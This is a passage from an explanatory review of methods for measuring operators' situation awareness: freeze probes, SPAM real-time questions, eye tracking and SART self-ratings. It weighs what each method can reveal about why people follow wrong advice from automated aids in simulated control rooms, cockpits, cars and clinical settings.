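| Type of question | Correct with display hidden | Correct with display visible |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 42% | 75% |
| Comprehension | 33% | 43% |
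| Projection | 44% | 46% |
| All questions | 39% | 57% |

Hiding the display greatly lowered scores on perception questions but barely changed scores on projection questions. When the display was visible, a player who had never noticed that a tank was full could check it after being asked. The higher scores therefore include things that players learned only because of the question, so the gap does not measure forgetting.

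Players had also taken a test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. As the critics would predict, those who did well on it gave more correct answers when the display was hidden, but not reliably so when it was visible. But when Gonzalez and Wimisberg directly compared this relationship between the two groups, the difference was not significant, and the groups were small. The link with working memory also weakened as players gained practice. They played the same scenario every time, so they may have learned when water would arrive and answered from that knowledge instead of remembering the screen.

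A related objection is that a good operator need not memorise a value that the display will show again at a glance, so failing to recall it would be reasonable. Endsley tells experimenters to ask even about information that seems unimportant to the operator, because it may have secondary importance, or may matter a great deal for a reason the operator has not noticed. This is a fair reply when the operator is monitoring a whole system, but it does not show that the operator needed to remember the value.

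The objection is weaker when an operator is checking a diagnosis. To reject the Berlin aid's wrong diagnosis, a student had to remember the nitrogen reading at least long enough to compare it with what the diagnosis implied. The student needed to know only that the reading was far below standard, not the exact figure. Questions with broad categories, like those used for nuclear control rooms, would therefore be fairer than questions that require an exact number.

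Operators can also learn from the questions what to look at. Endsley recommends drawing the questions at random from everything the operator ought to know, so that nobody can prepare for particular ones. She warns that if experimenters ask about only one area, an apparent improvement there may just reflect attention taken from other areas. Gonzalez and Wimisberg asked a broad range of questions but still suspected that these had drawn players' attention to parts of the task they should have been considering. Hints are even harder to avoid when operators are diagnosing a fault, because only a few readings bear on the diagnosis, and any question about the nitrogen flow during a nitrogen fault points to one of them.

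### When to freeze around a wrong recommendation

An experimenter who wants to explain a commission error can stop the task at four points.

| Moment of the freeze | What the answers can show | What spoils them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | How well the operator understood the situation without the aid | The operator has not yet seen or checked the advice; the questions may guide the later check |
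| Between advice and response | What the operator has taken in before deciding | The check may be unfinished; the questions and the pause may prompt further checking |
| Directly after the response | What the operator can report about the evidence for a decision already made | Forgetting, guessing from the diagnosis, a wish to justify the decision |
| After feedback | Whether the operator now understands what went wrong | The failure has told the operator that the aid was wrong |

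Freezing the task before the advice appears is most useful when the operator can already see the evidence, as when a doctor examines a patient before an alert. If the doctor can describe the evidence but then accepts advice that contradicts it, inattention is a less likely explanation. Researchers would learn little from such a freeze in the Berlin simulation, because students opened most of the relevant readings only after the aid had given them a diagnosis to check.

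Stopping the task between the advice and the student's response gives the closest measure of the state of mind that produces the error. Stopping then is also the most likely to prevent the error, because the questions may prompt the student to make a check they were about to skip.

One way round this is to freeze the task for a randomly chosen half of the participants, use only their answers, and observe what the other half do without interruption. No individual then supplies both an answer and an undisturbed decision, but the two groups together can still show that some people discounted the evidence:

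share who knew and followed the aid ≥ share who knew − share who rejected the advice.

Suppose 70% of the frozen group can report the contradiction, while 55% of the uninterrupted group reject the diagnosis. Even if everyone who rejected it knew of the contradiction, at least 15% must have known and followed the aid anyway. Freezing some people halfway through their check lowers this estimate, because they might have found the contradiction later. Asking whether the readings fit the diagnosis could make it too high, since some people would work out the answer only when asked. The method also needs many participants, because with 50 in each group the margin of error on the 15% is about 19 percentage points. The minimum can also be zero even when some people discount evidence.

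When the freeze comes directly after the response, as in the Berlin experiment, the questions cannot affect the decision, and the experimenter can compare each person's answers with their action and click log. Freezing at this point is the best single choice for sorting individual errors, provided that the operator has had no sign of whether the response was right. Even a long pause or a change in the experimenter's manner might reveal this. The operator's answers may still be a reconstruction, so they need the same caution as those of the three students who reported a normal nitrogen flow.

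A freeze after feedback measures what the student knows once the result of the repair is visible. When the repair has failed and the alarm has stayed red, the student can infer that some reading must have contradicted the diagnosis, and may reopen the displays to find it. A correct answer is then almost no evidence of what the student knew when approving the repair. A wrong answer is more informative, because a student who still cannot say what was wrong has probably not understood the fault and may struggle to recover from it. A freeze at this point therefore suits research on how operators take over after a failure.

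### Why random timing misses the failure

Random timing stops operators from preparing for a freeze. Endsley reports that when experimenters tied freezes to particular events or times, participants worked out the pattern. But a randomly timed freeze may miss a commission error, because the error happens within seconds and each participant can experience the first failure only once.

In the first Berlin experiment, students with the most automated aid took about 21 seconds to deal with a correct diagnosis. Suppose they would take as long over a wrong one, and an experimenter freezes the task at three random times in a 40-minute block, excluding the first three minutes. The chance that a freeze falls within those 21 seconds is about 3 × 21 / 2,220, or 2.8%, so in a study of 88 students it would happen to two or three. If one student in eight follows the wrong diagnosis, as in the second Berlin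 experiment, most likely no freeze would interrupt a student who was about to make that error.

Endsley advises collecting 30 to 60 answers to each question for each design in a comparison. If only 2.8% of participants are questioned at the right moment, even 30 answers would require more than 1,000 participants. Experimenters usually collect this many answers by questioning the same people repeatedly, but that is impossible here because after one failure and one set of questions, a participant knows that the aid can be wrong and which readings the experimenter cares about.

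The experimenter therefore has to tie the freeze to the event and hide the connection in some other way. Freezes after a few correct diagnoses would make the critical one less conspicuous, but they might also teach participants to check more carefully in case they are questioned. Practice freezes carry the same risk, though participants could practise on an unrelated task. Endsley suggests that cautious experimenters run half their trials without freezes, which is especially useful here. If participants who have never experienced a freeze make the error more often than those who have, the questioning has probably reduced errors in the second group.

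### Awareness when automation fails or takes over

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. They then studied people's situation awareness and how they coped when the system failed. An operator is "out of the loop" when automation has done the work for so long that the operator is poorly prepared to take over. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness also depended on how much control the operator had kept while the system was working.

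They thought the most likely cause was that people process information passively when they watch a system decide, rather than working through it as they would when deciding for themselves. Other explanations for out-of-the-loop problems include poor vigilance, loss of skill and changes in the feedback operators get from the system.

Awareness scores can support the claim that low awareness slowed operators down only if they measure what operators knew before the failure. Answers given afterwards could reflect confusion caused by the failure, or what quick operators learned while recovering. Even if the questions were asked at the right time, the result would be about how fast people take over, not why they accept a wrong recommendation, because someone can be slow to resume navigation without having received any false advice.

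Dao, Brandt and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Automation Assisted Aircraft Separation on Situation Awareness*, asked their questions directly after the pilots responded. Twelve airline pilots resolved conflicts between their own simulated aircraft and other traffic. In one condition they carried out the computer's solution, in another they could modify it, and in the third they worked out a solution themselves. Each scenario lasted about three minutes and then stopped for three questions, with the displays still visible, unlike in SAGAT.

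| Condition | Correct answers | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Computer's solution only | 73% | 27.2 seconds |
| Computer's solution, open to changes | 69% | 19.6 seconds |
| Pilot's own solution | 72% | 18.2 seconds |

The pilots answered about equally well in all three conditions, but took much longer when they had only carried out the computer's solution. Dao and colleagues conclude that pilots stay more aware when they take an active part. The order of the conditions weakens this conclusion. Every pilot began with the computer's solution and received training in the tool for changing routes only afterwards. That training may have taught them to find information on the display faster. The researchers found no improvement between the first and second halves of the automated trials, but that comparison can't rule out an effect of the later training.

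Pilots in the automated condition could not change the computer's solution, so the study does not show who would have accepted a wrong one. Equal accuracy is also hard to interpret because the displays stayed visible during the questions. A pilot who had ignored the other traffic could look it up once the question appeared, and only the longer answering time would show that.

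## Asking questions while the task keeps running

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) is the best-known real-time probe. Like Dao and colleagues, researchers using SPAM measure how long operators take to answer, but they keep the task running during the question. The psychologist Francis Durso and his colleagues developed the method in the 1990s, first with chess players and then with air traffic controllers.

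### Two response times

A SPAM question goes through these steps:

1. Before the session, the experimenter and an expert in the task write questions with short answers and choose a moment for each.
2. While the task runs, the experimenter gives a ready signal.
3. The operator accepts the question, or postpones it until there is time.
4. The experimenter asks the question and starts a timer.
5. The operator answers from memory or by looking at the displays, and the timer stops.

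Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic*, tried this with twelve air traffic control instructors in a 30-minute simulation. A ringing telephone, a normal part of a controller's work, signalled that a question was ready. Each controller answered six questions, three about the present (for example, which of two aircraft was lower) and three about the future (for example, whether two aircraft would get in each other's way). The controllers took almost ten seconds to pick up the telephone and about four more to answer the question.

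Researchers usually treat the time an operator takes to accept a question as a measure of workload, because a busy controller takes longer to pick up the telephone. The time to answer the question is treated as a measure of awareness, because someone who knows the answer, or where to find it, needs less time than someone who has to search.

| Operator | Time to accept | Time to answer | Total | Usual interpretation |
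|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 11 seconds | Had time to spare, but had to search |
| B | 12 seconds | 3 seconds | 15 seconds | Was busy, but knew the answer or where to find it |

Without the ready signal, the experimenter would have only the totals, and A would seem more aware than B.

The time to answer may also partly reflect how busy someone is. In the experiment described in *Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026), 50 psychology students with no experience of air traffic control rated their workload every two minutes, and those who reported a higher workload took longer to answer the questions. The paper's results section reports a significant correlation between workload and the time to accept, but its discussion says there was none.

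Answering time also depends on the question. Pilots in Dao and colleagues' study took about 29 seconds to answer questions about the future, compared with 17 or 18 seconds for questions about the present or past. Comparing operators' answering times is therefore fair only if they answer the same questions, and it is better if the experimenter also knows how quickly each operator usually responds.

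### Knowing where to look

Durso and colleagues argued that awareness sometimes consists of knowing where to find information. A controller does not have to memorise an aircraft's call sign, the name used for it on the radio, but does need to find it quickly when speaking to the pilot. They point out that controllers can be surprisingly bad at recalling information they normally have in view. If the controllers were relying on the screen, their poor recall would not mean that they lacked awareness.

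*The Effect of Situation Presence Assessment Method (SPAM) on Air Traffic Control* (Zhang, 2016) describes the chess experiment that led to SPAM. Experts, intermediate players and novices watched games between computers. Questions asked with the pieces in view distinguished the three skill levels better than eye tracking, the players' commentary or questions about an empty board.

Experts may think faster about chess, so the result does not prove that answering time measures awareness. Later work by Durso's group partly addresses this objection. According to Strybel and colleagues, SPAM answering times predicted how well novice controllers performed even after the researchers controlled for differences in cognitive skills.

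If this theory is right, an operator who opened a reading and can't recall it may still have been aware of the situation. This may apply to the four Berlin students whom Manzey and colleagues classed as looking without seeing. A student who had compared a reading with the diagnosis and found nothing wrong would have had little reason to remember the figure, especially since one click would bring it back. So a missing answer is weak evidence that the student had not taken the reading in.

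However, three of the four had wrongly reported a standard nitrogen flow. Relying on the display would explain answering "I don't know", but not a false belief about what it had shown.

Knowing where to look was also not enough for their task. All four students had just found and opened the readings they needed. If the experimenter had asked for the nitrogen flow with the displays available, they could probably have given the correct figure within seconds and scored well for awareness. But to reject the diagnosis, they had to notice that the figure contradicted it. The theory suits information an operator will need later, such as a call sign, better than a contradiction the operator has to notice before acting.

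### Whether the questions disturb the work

Answering a question takes some of an operator's attention away from the task, and the ready signal may not fully prevent this. Durso and two colleagues tested for this effect in 2006 with students playing a simplified air traffic control game. Zhang reports that they found no significant difference in delays or errors between games with and without questions, but all three measures were slightly worse with questions. When Russell Pierce and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2008, students who received questions guided fewer aircraft correctly to their destinations.

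In 2012, Pierce counted the commands that students gave to aircraft in seven-second periods, from 21 seconds before the ready signal for each question to 21 seconds after it. Between seven and 21 seconds after the signal, they gave significantly fewer commands than students did at the same points in games without questions. They also handled fewer aircraft correctly over the whole game, but they did not report a higher workload. A workload questionnaire at the end of a session can therefore miss this kind of disturbance.

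Zhang then tested 16 air traffic management students in a more realistic simulator. Each student worked through two 15-minute scenarios with 14 aircraft, one with four SPAM questions and one without any.

| Measure | Without questions | With questions | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time an aircraft spent in the sector | 771.3 seconds | 774.0 seconds | 0.132 |
| Operational errors | 2.69 | 2.75 | 0.903 |
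| Overall workload score | 48.2 | 53.5 | 0.069 |
| Mental demand score | 10.8 | 12.3 | 0.051 |

The students gave significantly fewer commands in the scenario with questions (p = 0.026). Zhang concluded that performance was worse just after a question, but the statistics do not establish this. The count covered the minute before and the minute after each ready signal, and the difference between the scenarios did not change significantly over that time (p = 0.151). Perhaps the students were still recovering from the previous question or holding back because they expected the next one. Fewer commands also do not necessarily mean worse control, since errors and delays hardly changed.

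The 2026 experiment used more demanding questions. Every two minutes, students in four of the five groups received a telephone call with three yes-or-no questions. One group was asked about perception, one about comprehension and one about projection, while the fourth got one question of each kind. The control group received no calls in the first 16-minute scenario and had the fewest conflicts (aircraft coming too close together), while the projection group had the most.

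This suggests that harder questions disturb people more, but each group had only about ten students, all beginners. They also received three questions at a time on a fixed schedule, which is more intrusive than the occasional single question Durso and colleagues used. The paper cites experiments by Silva and colleagues (2013) and Keeler and colleagues (2015) that accounted for expertise or the level of automation and found no interference with performance.

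Whether questions change what operators know matters even more for research on commission errors. Bacon and Strybel tested this in 2013 by varying how closely their questions related to upcoming traffic events. According to the 2026 paper, the content of the questions had no consistent effect on those later events. This is reassuring for studies of general awareness, but a wrong diagnosis is a harder case because the relevant event is already under way and a single reading may be enough to expose the error.

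### Comparisons with freezing the task

Endsley compared SAGAT and SPAM in a 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies. She found that the two methods predicted performance about equally well, but SAGAT was more sensitive, meaning that it more often detected a difference between the designs or conditions under study. She also concluded that SPAM was more intrusive and could add to workload.

Endsley developed SAGAT, so she had an interest in the result, which is a reason to check it independently but not to dismiss it. The comparison of sensitivity is also limited because researchers mostly used the two methods in different studies. If the SPAM studies happened to compare designs that differed less in their effect on awareness, SPAM would seem less sensitive even if it were just as good.

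Results are less one-sided in studies that used both methods. In a simulated submarine tracking task, Shayne Loft and colleagues found in 2015 that both SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance. SAGAT slightly raised the workload participants reported but did not harm their performance. Zhang cites an earlier study by Endsley and three colleagues in which ten qualified controllers rated SAGAT as more intrusive than SPAM. Controllers may dislike a freeze without performing worse afterwards, so those ratings do not refute Endsley's later conclusion.

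Durso and colleagues also tested their twelve controllers with both methods, and the better method depended on the measure of performance. Together with workload ratings, SPAM accounted for 53% of the variation in an expert's evaluations of the controllers, while SAGAT accounted for 14%. For the number of control actions left to do at the end, SAGAT and a workload rating accounted for 74%, while SPAM accounted for 13%. These percentages could easily change in another sample, because the study had so few people and a lenient threshold for including a measure (p < 0.15).

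*Reactivity Effects* disagrees with Endsley and prefers SPAM, arguing that a freeze forces people to stop their main task suddenly and that SPAM's interference is small enough to justify using it. But the experiment had no condition with freezes, so it doesn't show which method disturbs people more.

### Questions about a wrong recommendation

It is unclear whether SPAM scores predict who will catch an error. Durso and colleagues planted errors in two other scenarios. In one case, a pilot read back an instruction incorrectly, and in another, a colleague entered a wrong route that then appeared on the radar screen. The controllers noticed only about half of the errors. None of the awareness measures predicted how many errors controllers would catch when they worked alone.

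Controllers who caught more errors when working with a colleague later took longer to pick up the telephone in the SPAM scenario. Durso and colleagues suggest that these controllers were more reluctant to shift their attention from the current situation. If so, a long delay before picking up can indicate careful monitoring as well as high workload.

Letting operators postpone a question is a serious problem when the decision takes only seconds. If the Berlin students with the most automated aid accepted and answered questions as slowly as Durso's controllers, a single question would take about 14 of the 21 seconds the students typically spent on a diagnosis. Many would probably approve or reject the diagnosis before accepting the question, so the experimenter could not measure what they knew when they decided.

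The missing answers could also bias the result, because the operators who are too busy to answer may be the ones most likely to have checked too little. Suppose that 60 of 100 operators accept a question before deciding, and 80% of them know that a reading contradicts the aid. The other 40 are too busy to accept in time, and only 30% of them know. Across all 100 operators, 60% know, but an experimenter who counts only the answers given before the decision would get 80%.

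If the operator does accept the question in time, asking about the contradictory reading may prevent the error. A student who had not planned to open the nitrogen reading now has to open it to answer. This side effect might be useful at work, and *Situation Awareness Prompts* (Kim, Borst and Mulder, 2022) proposes prompts for controllers who supervise automation. In an experiment, a question about an unrelated reading would be less likely to alert the operator to the contradiction, but the researcher would also learn less about whether the operator had already noticed it.

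Even a quick, correct answer does not show that the operator knew it beforehand. A nitrogen reading takes one click to open, so a student who had never looked at it could report the flow almost as quickly as one who had. The click log would show whether the student opened the reading after hearing the question. If not, the answer came from memory or was a guess based on the diagnosis. In a control room where every gauge is in view, the experimenter would need eye tracking to find this out.

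Researchers could also use the fresh look to test why operators follow a wrong diagnosis. During one, they could ask one group of operators to read out the nitrogen flow and leave another group alone. If far fewer operators in the questioned group followed the aid, many of the errors in the other group probably came from not looking at the reading or not taking it in. An operator who read out the low figure and still approved the diagnosis would have discounted the figure or failed to see what it meant. Skitka used similar reasoning in her written scenarios, but here the operators would still be under time pressure and would have their own experience of the aid. As with freezes, the experimenters would also have to ask the same question during some correct diagnoses.

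## Eye movements and self-ratings as evidence of awareness

An eye tracker records what operators look at up to the moment they decide. Because it involves no questions, it can't prompt the check it is meant to measure, as a real-time probe can. Ratings that operators give after the task don't affect the decision either. But operators can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows, and they can't report a gap in their knowledge that they never noticed.

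### What an eye tracker records

People see fine detail only at the centre of their gaze, so to read a figure they have to hold their eyes almost still on it for a moment. This pause is called a fixation. Researchers mark out an area around each item on a display and work out from the fixations when, and for how long, someone looked at it. In the Berlin life-support simulation, the measures would apply to the contradictory nitrogen reading like this:

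| Measure | Definition | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation | A pause of the eyes within the area | Without one before the approval, the student probably did not read the figure |
| Dwell time | Total time spent looking at the area | A longer look than during correct diagnoses may mean that the student noticed something odd |
| Time to first fixation | Delay between the information appearing and the first look at it | A late first look may mean that the student had already accepted the diagnosis |

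Manzey and colleagues could time only how long each reading stayed open.

Eye tracking is good at detecting incomplete checking, though *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that people can be aware of things they have not fixated. It is much worse at distinguishing looking without seeing from discounting, because in both cases the operator looks at the contradictory reading.

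### Pilots who looked at the mode display

Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) recorded the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour flight in a full simulator. The scenario included several difficult events involving the autopilot, which can fly the aircraft in different modes. One mode might hold a chosen speed during a climb, while another holds a chosen rate of climb. Short labels on the display show which mode is active, and the autopilot sometimes changes modes without a command from the pilot.

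The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the mode labels. They often failed to verify a mode they had just selected or to notice when the autopilot changed modes. Sometimes they looked at a label but did not process it deeply enough to understand what it meant for the aircraft's behaviour.

Researchers often cite the study for those last cases, as evidence that a fixation does not guarantee awareness. However, a pilot may have read the label correctly without knowing what the mode would do. Such a pilot has perceived the information but not comprehended it, and would probably benefit more from training than from a brighter label. Eye movements alone could not have shown this, but Sarter and her colleagues also examined the pilots' understanding of the automation and found gaps in their knowledge of the more complex modes.

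### Drivers who hit an obstacle in plain view

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested drivers on a Swedish track in a car that steered itself and kept its distance from the car ahead. The drivers were Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve developing automation. In two of the three experiments, the researchers told 76 drivers to supervise the car and explained that it had limitations. A warning appeared on the dashboard if they looked away too much, and 30 of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

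The automation drove reliably, except for a planned drift out of the lane that 16 of the drivers experienced after 15 minutes. After half an hour, the car in front swerved, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car in the lane about three seconds ahead. The automation did not react, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. The crash rate was similar whether or not drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel.

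Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2020), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed the same drivers in more detail. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. They had also been slower to show surprise than the drivers who avoided the obstacle, and some never put their hands on the wheel. One would expect this behaviour from people who saw the obstacle but thought the car would deal with it. Victor and colleagues therefore conclude that supervising automation depends on understanding when to act as well as on watching the road.

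The evidence that these drivers had seen the obstacle is indirect, because the researchers judged from video only whether each driver was looking along the car's path or away from it. A driver who was looking ahead had the obstacle in view, but might have been watching the other car swerve, or looking at the obstacle without taking it in. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Not watching the road earlier may therefore have contributed to the crashes, even if the drivers were looking ahead at the end. High trust in the car could have led them both to pay less attention earlier and to expect the car to avoid the obstacle.

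The drivers' reported expectations are also hard to interpret. Pipkorn and colleagues write that 74% of those who avoided the obstacle "did expect or were uncertain about" an intervention by the automation. They present this as a contrast with the drivers who crashed, so the word "not" is probably missing before "expect". If the sentence is correct as printed, many drivers with a similar expectation still steered away in time, and the expectation explains less about why others crashed.

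The crashes are closer to omission errors than to commission errors, because the car kept driving and gave no warning, diagnosis or recommendation for the driver to follow. But these drivers may have seen the problem and left it to the automation, whereas an operator who makes an omission error misses it. An operator who reads a gauge that contradicts the aid could make a similar assumption, for example that the aid has already taken the reading into account.

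Victor and colleagues did not include a group that drove manually, so their results do not show how many drivers would have hit the obstacle without automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) compares driving with and without automation, using other hazards in a simulator. Drivers using automation took longer to brake or steer and came closer to a collision. Automation had no consistent effect on how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, so time to first fixation alone would not have revealed their slower response.

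### Predicting performance from gaze

de Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, argue that eye movements could replace freeze probes, partly because they do not depend on memory. In their experiment, 86 students watched six dials with randomly moving pointers and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a marked threshold. After each of seven 90-second videos, the screen went blank, and the students drew where they thought each pointer had stopped.

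The researchers scored three things:

- **Performance** was the share of crossings for which the student pressed the bar within half a second.
- **Gaze** was the share of crossings for which the student looked at the right dial within half a second.
- **Recall** was the share of the 42 pointers that the student drew on the correct side of the threshold.

Students' gaze scores correlated strongly with their performance (r = 0.78), while their recall correlated only weakly with it (r = 0.20). With 86 students, the weaker correlation could be due to chance.

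This result is weaker support for eye tracking than it appears. The gaze score covered the same crossings as the performance score, about 600 per student, and it is hard to respond to a pointer without looking at it. The recall test covered only the pointers' final positions, which had no meaning and which the students had no further use for. The students placed 57.7% of the pointers on the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

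The recall scores also barely measured differences between students. Their standard deviation was 8.6 percentage points, and luck alone would have produced about 7.6 if every student had had the same 57.7% chance of getting each pointer right. Scores that are mostly luck can't correlate strongly with anything. Freeze probes have done better in more realistic tasks. Among the studies that de Winter and colleagues review, SAGAT scores correlated at 0.41 with how well 41 pilots handled emergencies in a simulator, and at 0.44 with how well 190 people avoided crashes in a simple driving simulator.

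For individual crossings, gaze was a much poorer guide to performance (r = 0.31).

| | Pressed the bar | Did not press |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the dial | 20,839 (60.8%) | 13,445 (39.2%) |
| Did not look | 5,208 (28.4%) | 13,135 (71.6%) |

The 13,445 crossings in the top right are not all cases of looking without seeing, because the researchers also counted looks that ended just before the pointer crossed or began just afterwards. The 5,208 in the bottom left do not prove that students saw those pointers out of the corner of their eye. A crossing occurred about once a second, so a press meant for one dial could easily match a crossing on another.

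A gaze score also requires the researcher to know where people ought to look. A computer could work this out for the dials, and the Berlin researchers' lists of necessary readings would allow a similar score. Scoring would be harder for a pilot facing an unfamiliar fault, when even experts might disagree about which instrument mattered. De Winter and colleagues also acknowledge that drivers sometimes crash because they look at something and fail to see it. Their method would count those drivers as aware of it.

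### Doctors looking at wrong AI advice

Two recent studies tracked the eyes of medical staff while they used AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 medical students and doctors whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each person judged 24 images, and the AI advice was wrong for six. Half could also open a card that suggested where to look on the image and what signs to look for.

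| When the advice was wrong | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze shifts between advice and image | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Time looking at the image | 4.26 seconds | 5.12 seconds |
| Accepted the advice | 48.8% | 43.5% |
| Accepted it without a recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |

People with the card looked back and forth more often and spent longer on the image. They also accepted wrong advice slightly less often, but Han and colleagues do not claim that the card improved diagnosis. They do not treat the extra looking as proof of better checking either, since people may also look back and forth because they are uncertain or because the display takes more effort to use.

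In about three-quarters of the cases in which people accepted wrong advice, they had made no recorded check, meaning that they had not zoomed in, inspected part of the image or opened the card. This does not show that their checking was incomplete, because the X-ray was always on the screen and they could study it without touching anything. Eye tracking could help, but Han and colleagues do not report separately how long people looked at the image when they accepted wrong advice and when they rejected it, so the gaze data cannot show whether those who made the error had looked less.

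Some of the acceptances may not have been commission errors. There were only two possible answers, so someone who ignored the advice and guessed would have agreed with it half the time. The experiment had no group that worked without advice, which would have shown how hard the images were. The researchers also took the correct answers from the labels in a public collection of X-rays, not from a fresh diagnosis, so any mislabelled image could have made good advice count as wrong.

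In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 intensive care doctors treat a mannequin in a simulated ward. Each doctor saw six cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After examining the patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the doses that an AI system recommended. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, usually because a dose was far too high or too low. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% when it includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion.

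The 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data made 37% more fixations on the AI screen when the recommendation was unsafe, but they did not look more at the AI's explanations. They also did not look more at the patient's chart or vital signs, which Festor and colleagues take as a sign that the doctors were not investigating why the advice might be unsafe.

But the doctors had already studied the patient and chosen their own doses before they saw the advice. To reject an extreme dose, they only had to compare it with the one they had in mind. This comparison is a form of verification, but it doesn't show up in eye movements because the doctors do it from memory. A researcher who counted only looks at the chart after the advice appeared would wrongly conclude that these doctors had not checked the advice.

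The extra looks at the AI screen are not clear evidence of awareness either. Doctors may have spotted a problem, or they may have found the numbers surprising and been trying to make sense of them. As in the X-ray study, the researchers do not compare the gaze of doctors who accepted unsafe advice with that of doctors who rejected it. The comparison would have been weak anyway, because there were so few acceptances and only half the doctors had eye data.

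### Rating one's own awareness

It is much cheaper to ask operators how aware they were. The best-known rating scale is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor, one of the critics of recall tests, developed around 1990. In its full version, operators rate ten aspects of the task from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands on their attention, four the attention they had available (the supply), and three their understanding of the situation. The score is

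SART = understanding − (demand − supply).

The score can range from −14 to 46. The invented ratings below are for two students in the Berlin simulation who have just responded to a wrong diagnosis. Student A looked at the nitrogen reading, thought it was normal and approved the diagnosis. Student B saw that the flow was too low and rejected the diagnosis.

| Rating | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
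| Demand: instability, complexity, variability | 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 | 5 + 6 + 5 = 16 |
| Supply: alertness, concentration, division of attention, spare capacity | 5 + 5 + 4 + 5 = 19 | 6 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 18 |
| Understanding: amount of information, quality of information, familiarity | 6 + 6 + 5 = 17 | 5 + 3 + 5 = 13 |
| SART score | 17 − (7 − 19) = 29 | 13 − (16 − 18) = 15 |

Student A scores almost twice as high as student B, despite having missed the low flow, the one fact that mattered. Both students rated honestly. Student A believes the readings agreed with the diagnosis, so the situation seems simple and the information good. Student B has found a conflict, which makes the task harder and the information less trustworthy. Student A would have to know about the low flow to give a lower rating, but knowing about it would close the gap in awareness.

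The formula also mixes awareness with workload. If student A had been busier and rated demand nine points higher, the score would have fallen from 29 to 20 with no change in understanding. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload increased in a task with unmanned vehicles. But researchers can discover such a relationship only by measuring the two separately, and SART's formula builds it into the score.

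Waiting until operators know the outcome does not solve the problem, because the outcome can distort their ratings. If the alarm stays red after the repair, student A will realise that something was wrong and may lower the understanding rating from 17 to 9. That would reduce the score to 21, although what the student knew when approving the diagnosis has not changed. A good outcome can raise ratings, because an operator who guessed correctly may remember having understood the situation.

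The driving study has a similar weakness, because drivers rated their trust in the automation after the event. Pipkorn and colleagues report that only drivers with high trust crashed, but drivers who had just hit a garbage bag had an obvious reason to say that they trusted the car to avoid it. Those who steered around it could take their own action as evidence that they did not. High trust may well have contributed to the crashes, but a rating from before the obstacle appeared would be better evidence.

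Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness*, found that self-ratings diverge from objective measures, so researchers can't substitute SART for SAGAT. The two scores do sometimes rise together. In *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* (2024), for example, both were higher when operators received only a sound to warn them of enemy obstacles. But group averages can rise together even if the individuals who rate themselves highest are not the ones who know most, and a study of commission errors has to classify individuals.

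Ratings are more useful when they concern a single answer. The students who watched the dials rated their confidence in their drawings at about 4 out of 10, and their doubt was justified because they had done little better than guess. People can often tell when they don't know something, but they can't tell when a firm belief is false. Confidence ratings could therefore help identify Berlin students who had guessed the nitrogen flow, but not those who firmly believed a wrong figure.

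## Clinicians who follow wrong prescribing alerts and wrong AI advice

The eye-tracking studies of AI advice did not show whether doctors who accepted wrong advice had looked less at the evidence. An Australian group used a simpler measure, recording whether medical students opened the drug reference page that contradicted a false alert. The students followed most of the false alerts, and in about a third of these errors they had opened that page.

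### False alerts for safe medicines

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), David Lyell, Enrico Coiera, Farah Magrabi and four colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe on a simulated hospital system. The students were in the last two years of their degrees and would soon be working as junior doctors. Each student worked through nine scenarios, which gave a short patient history and a list of three or eight medicines. The students had to prescribe every medicine on the list except one that was dangerous for that patient.

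In three of the scenarios, the system had no alerts. In another three, it showed an alert if the student entered the dangerous medicine. In the remaining three, it showed no alert for the dangerous medicine but showed a false alert for a safe one. The student could then remove the safe medicine, or override the alert and give a reason. The alert also linked to the medicine's page in the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard reference.

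The experimenters told the students that the alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect". They instructed the students to always double-check the alerts in the handbook, and to believe the handbook if the two disagreed. A commission error in this experiment meant following an alert that the handbook did not support, and so leaving out a medicine that the patient needed.

| Scenario | Safe medicine left out, no alerts | Safe medicine left out, false alert |
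|---|---|---|
| Three medicines | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Three medicines, with an interruption | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Eight medicines | 12.5% | 64.2% |
| All | 7.4% | 64.3% |

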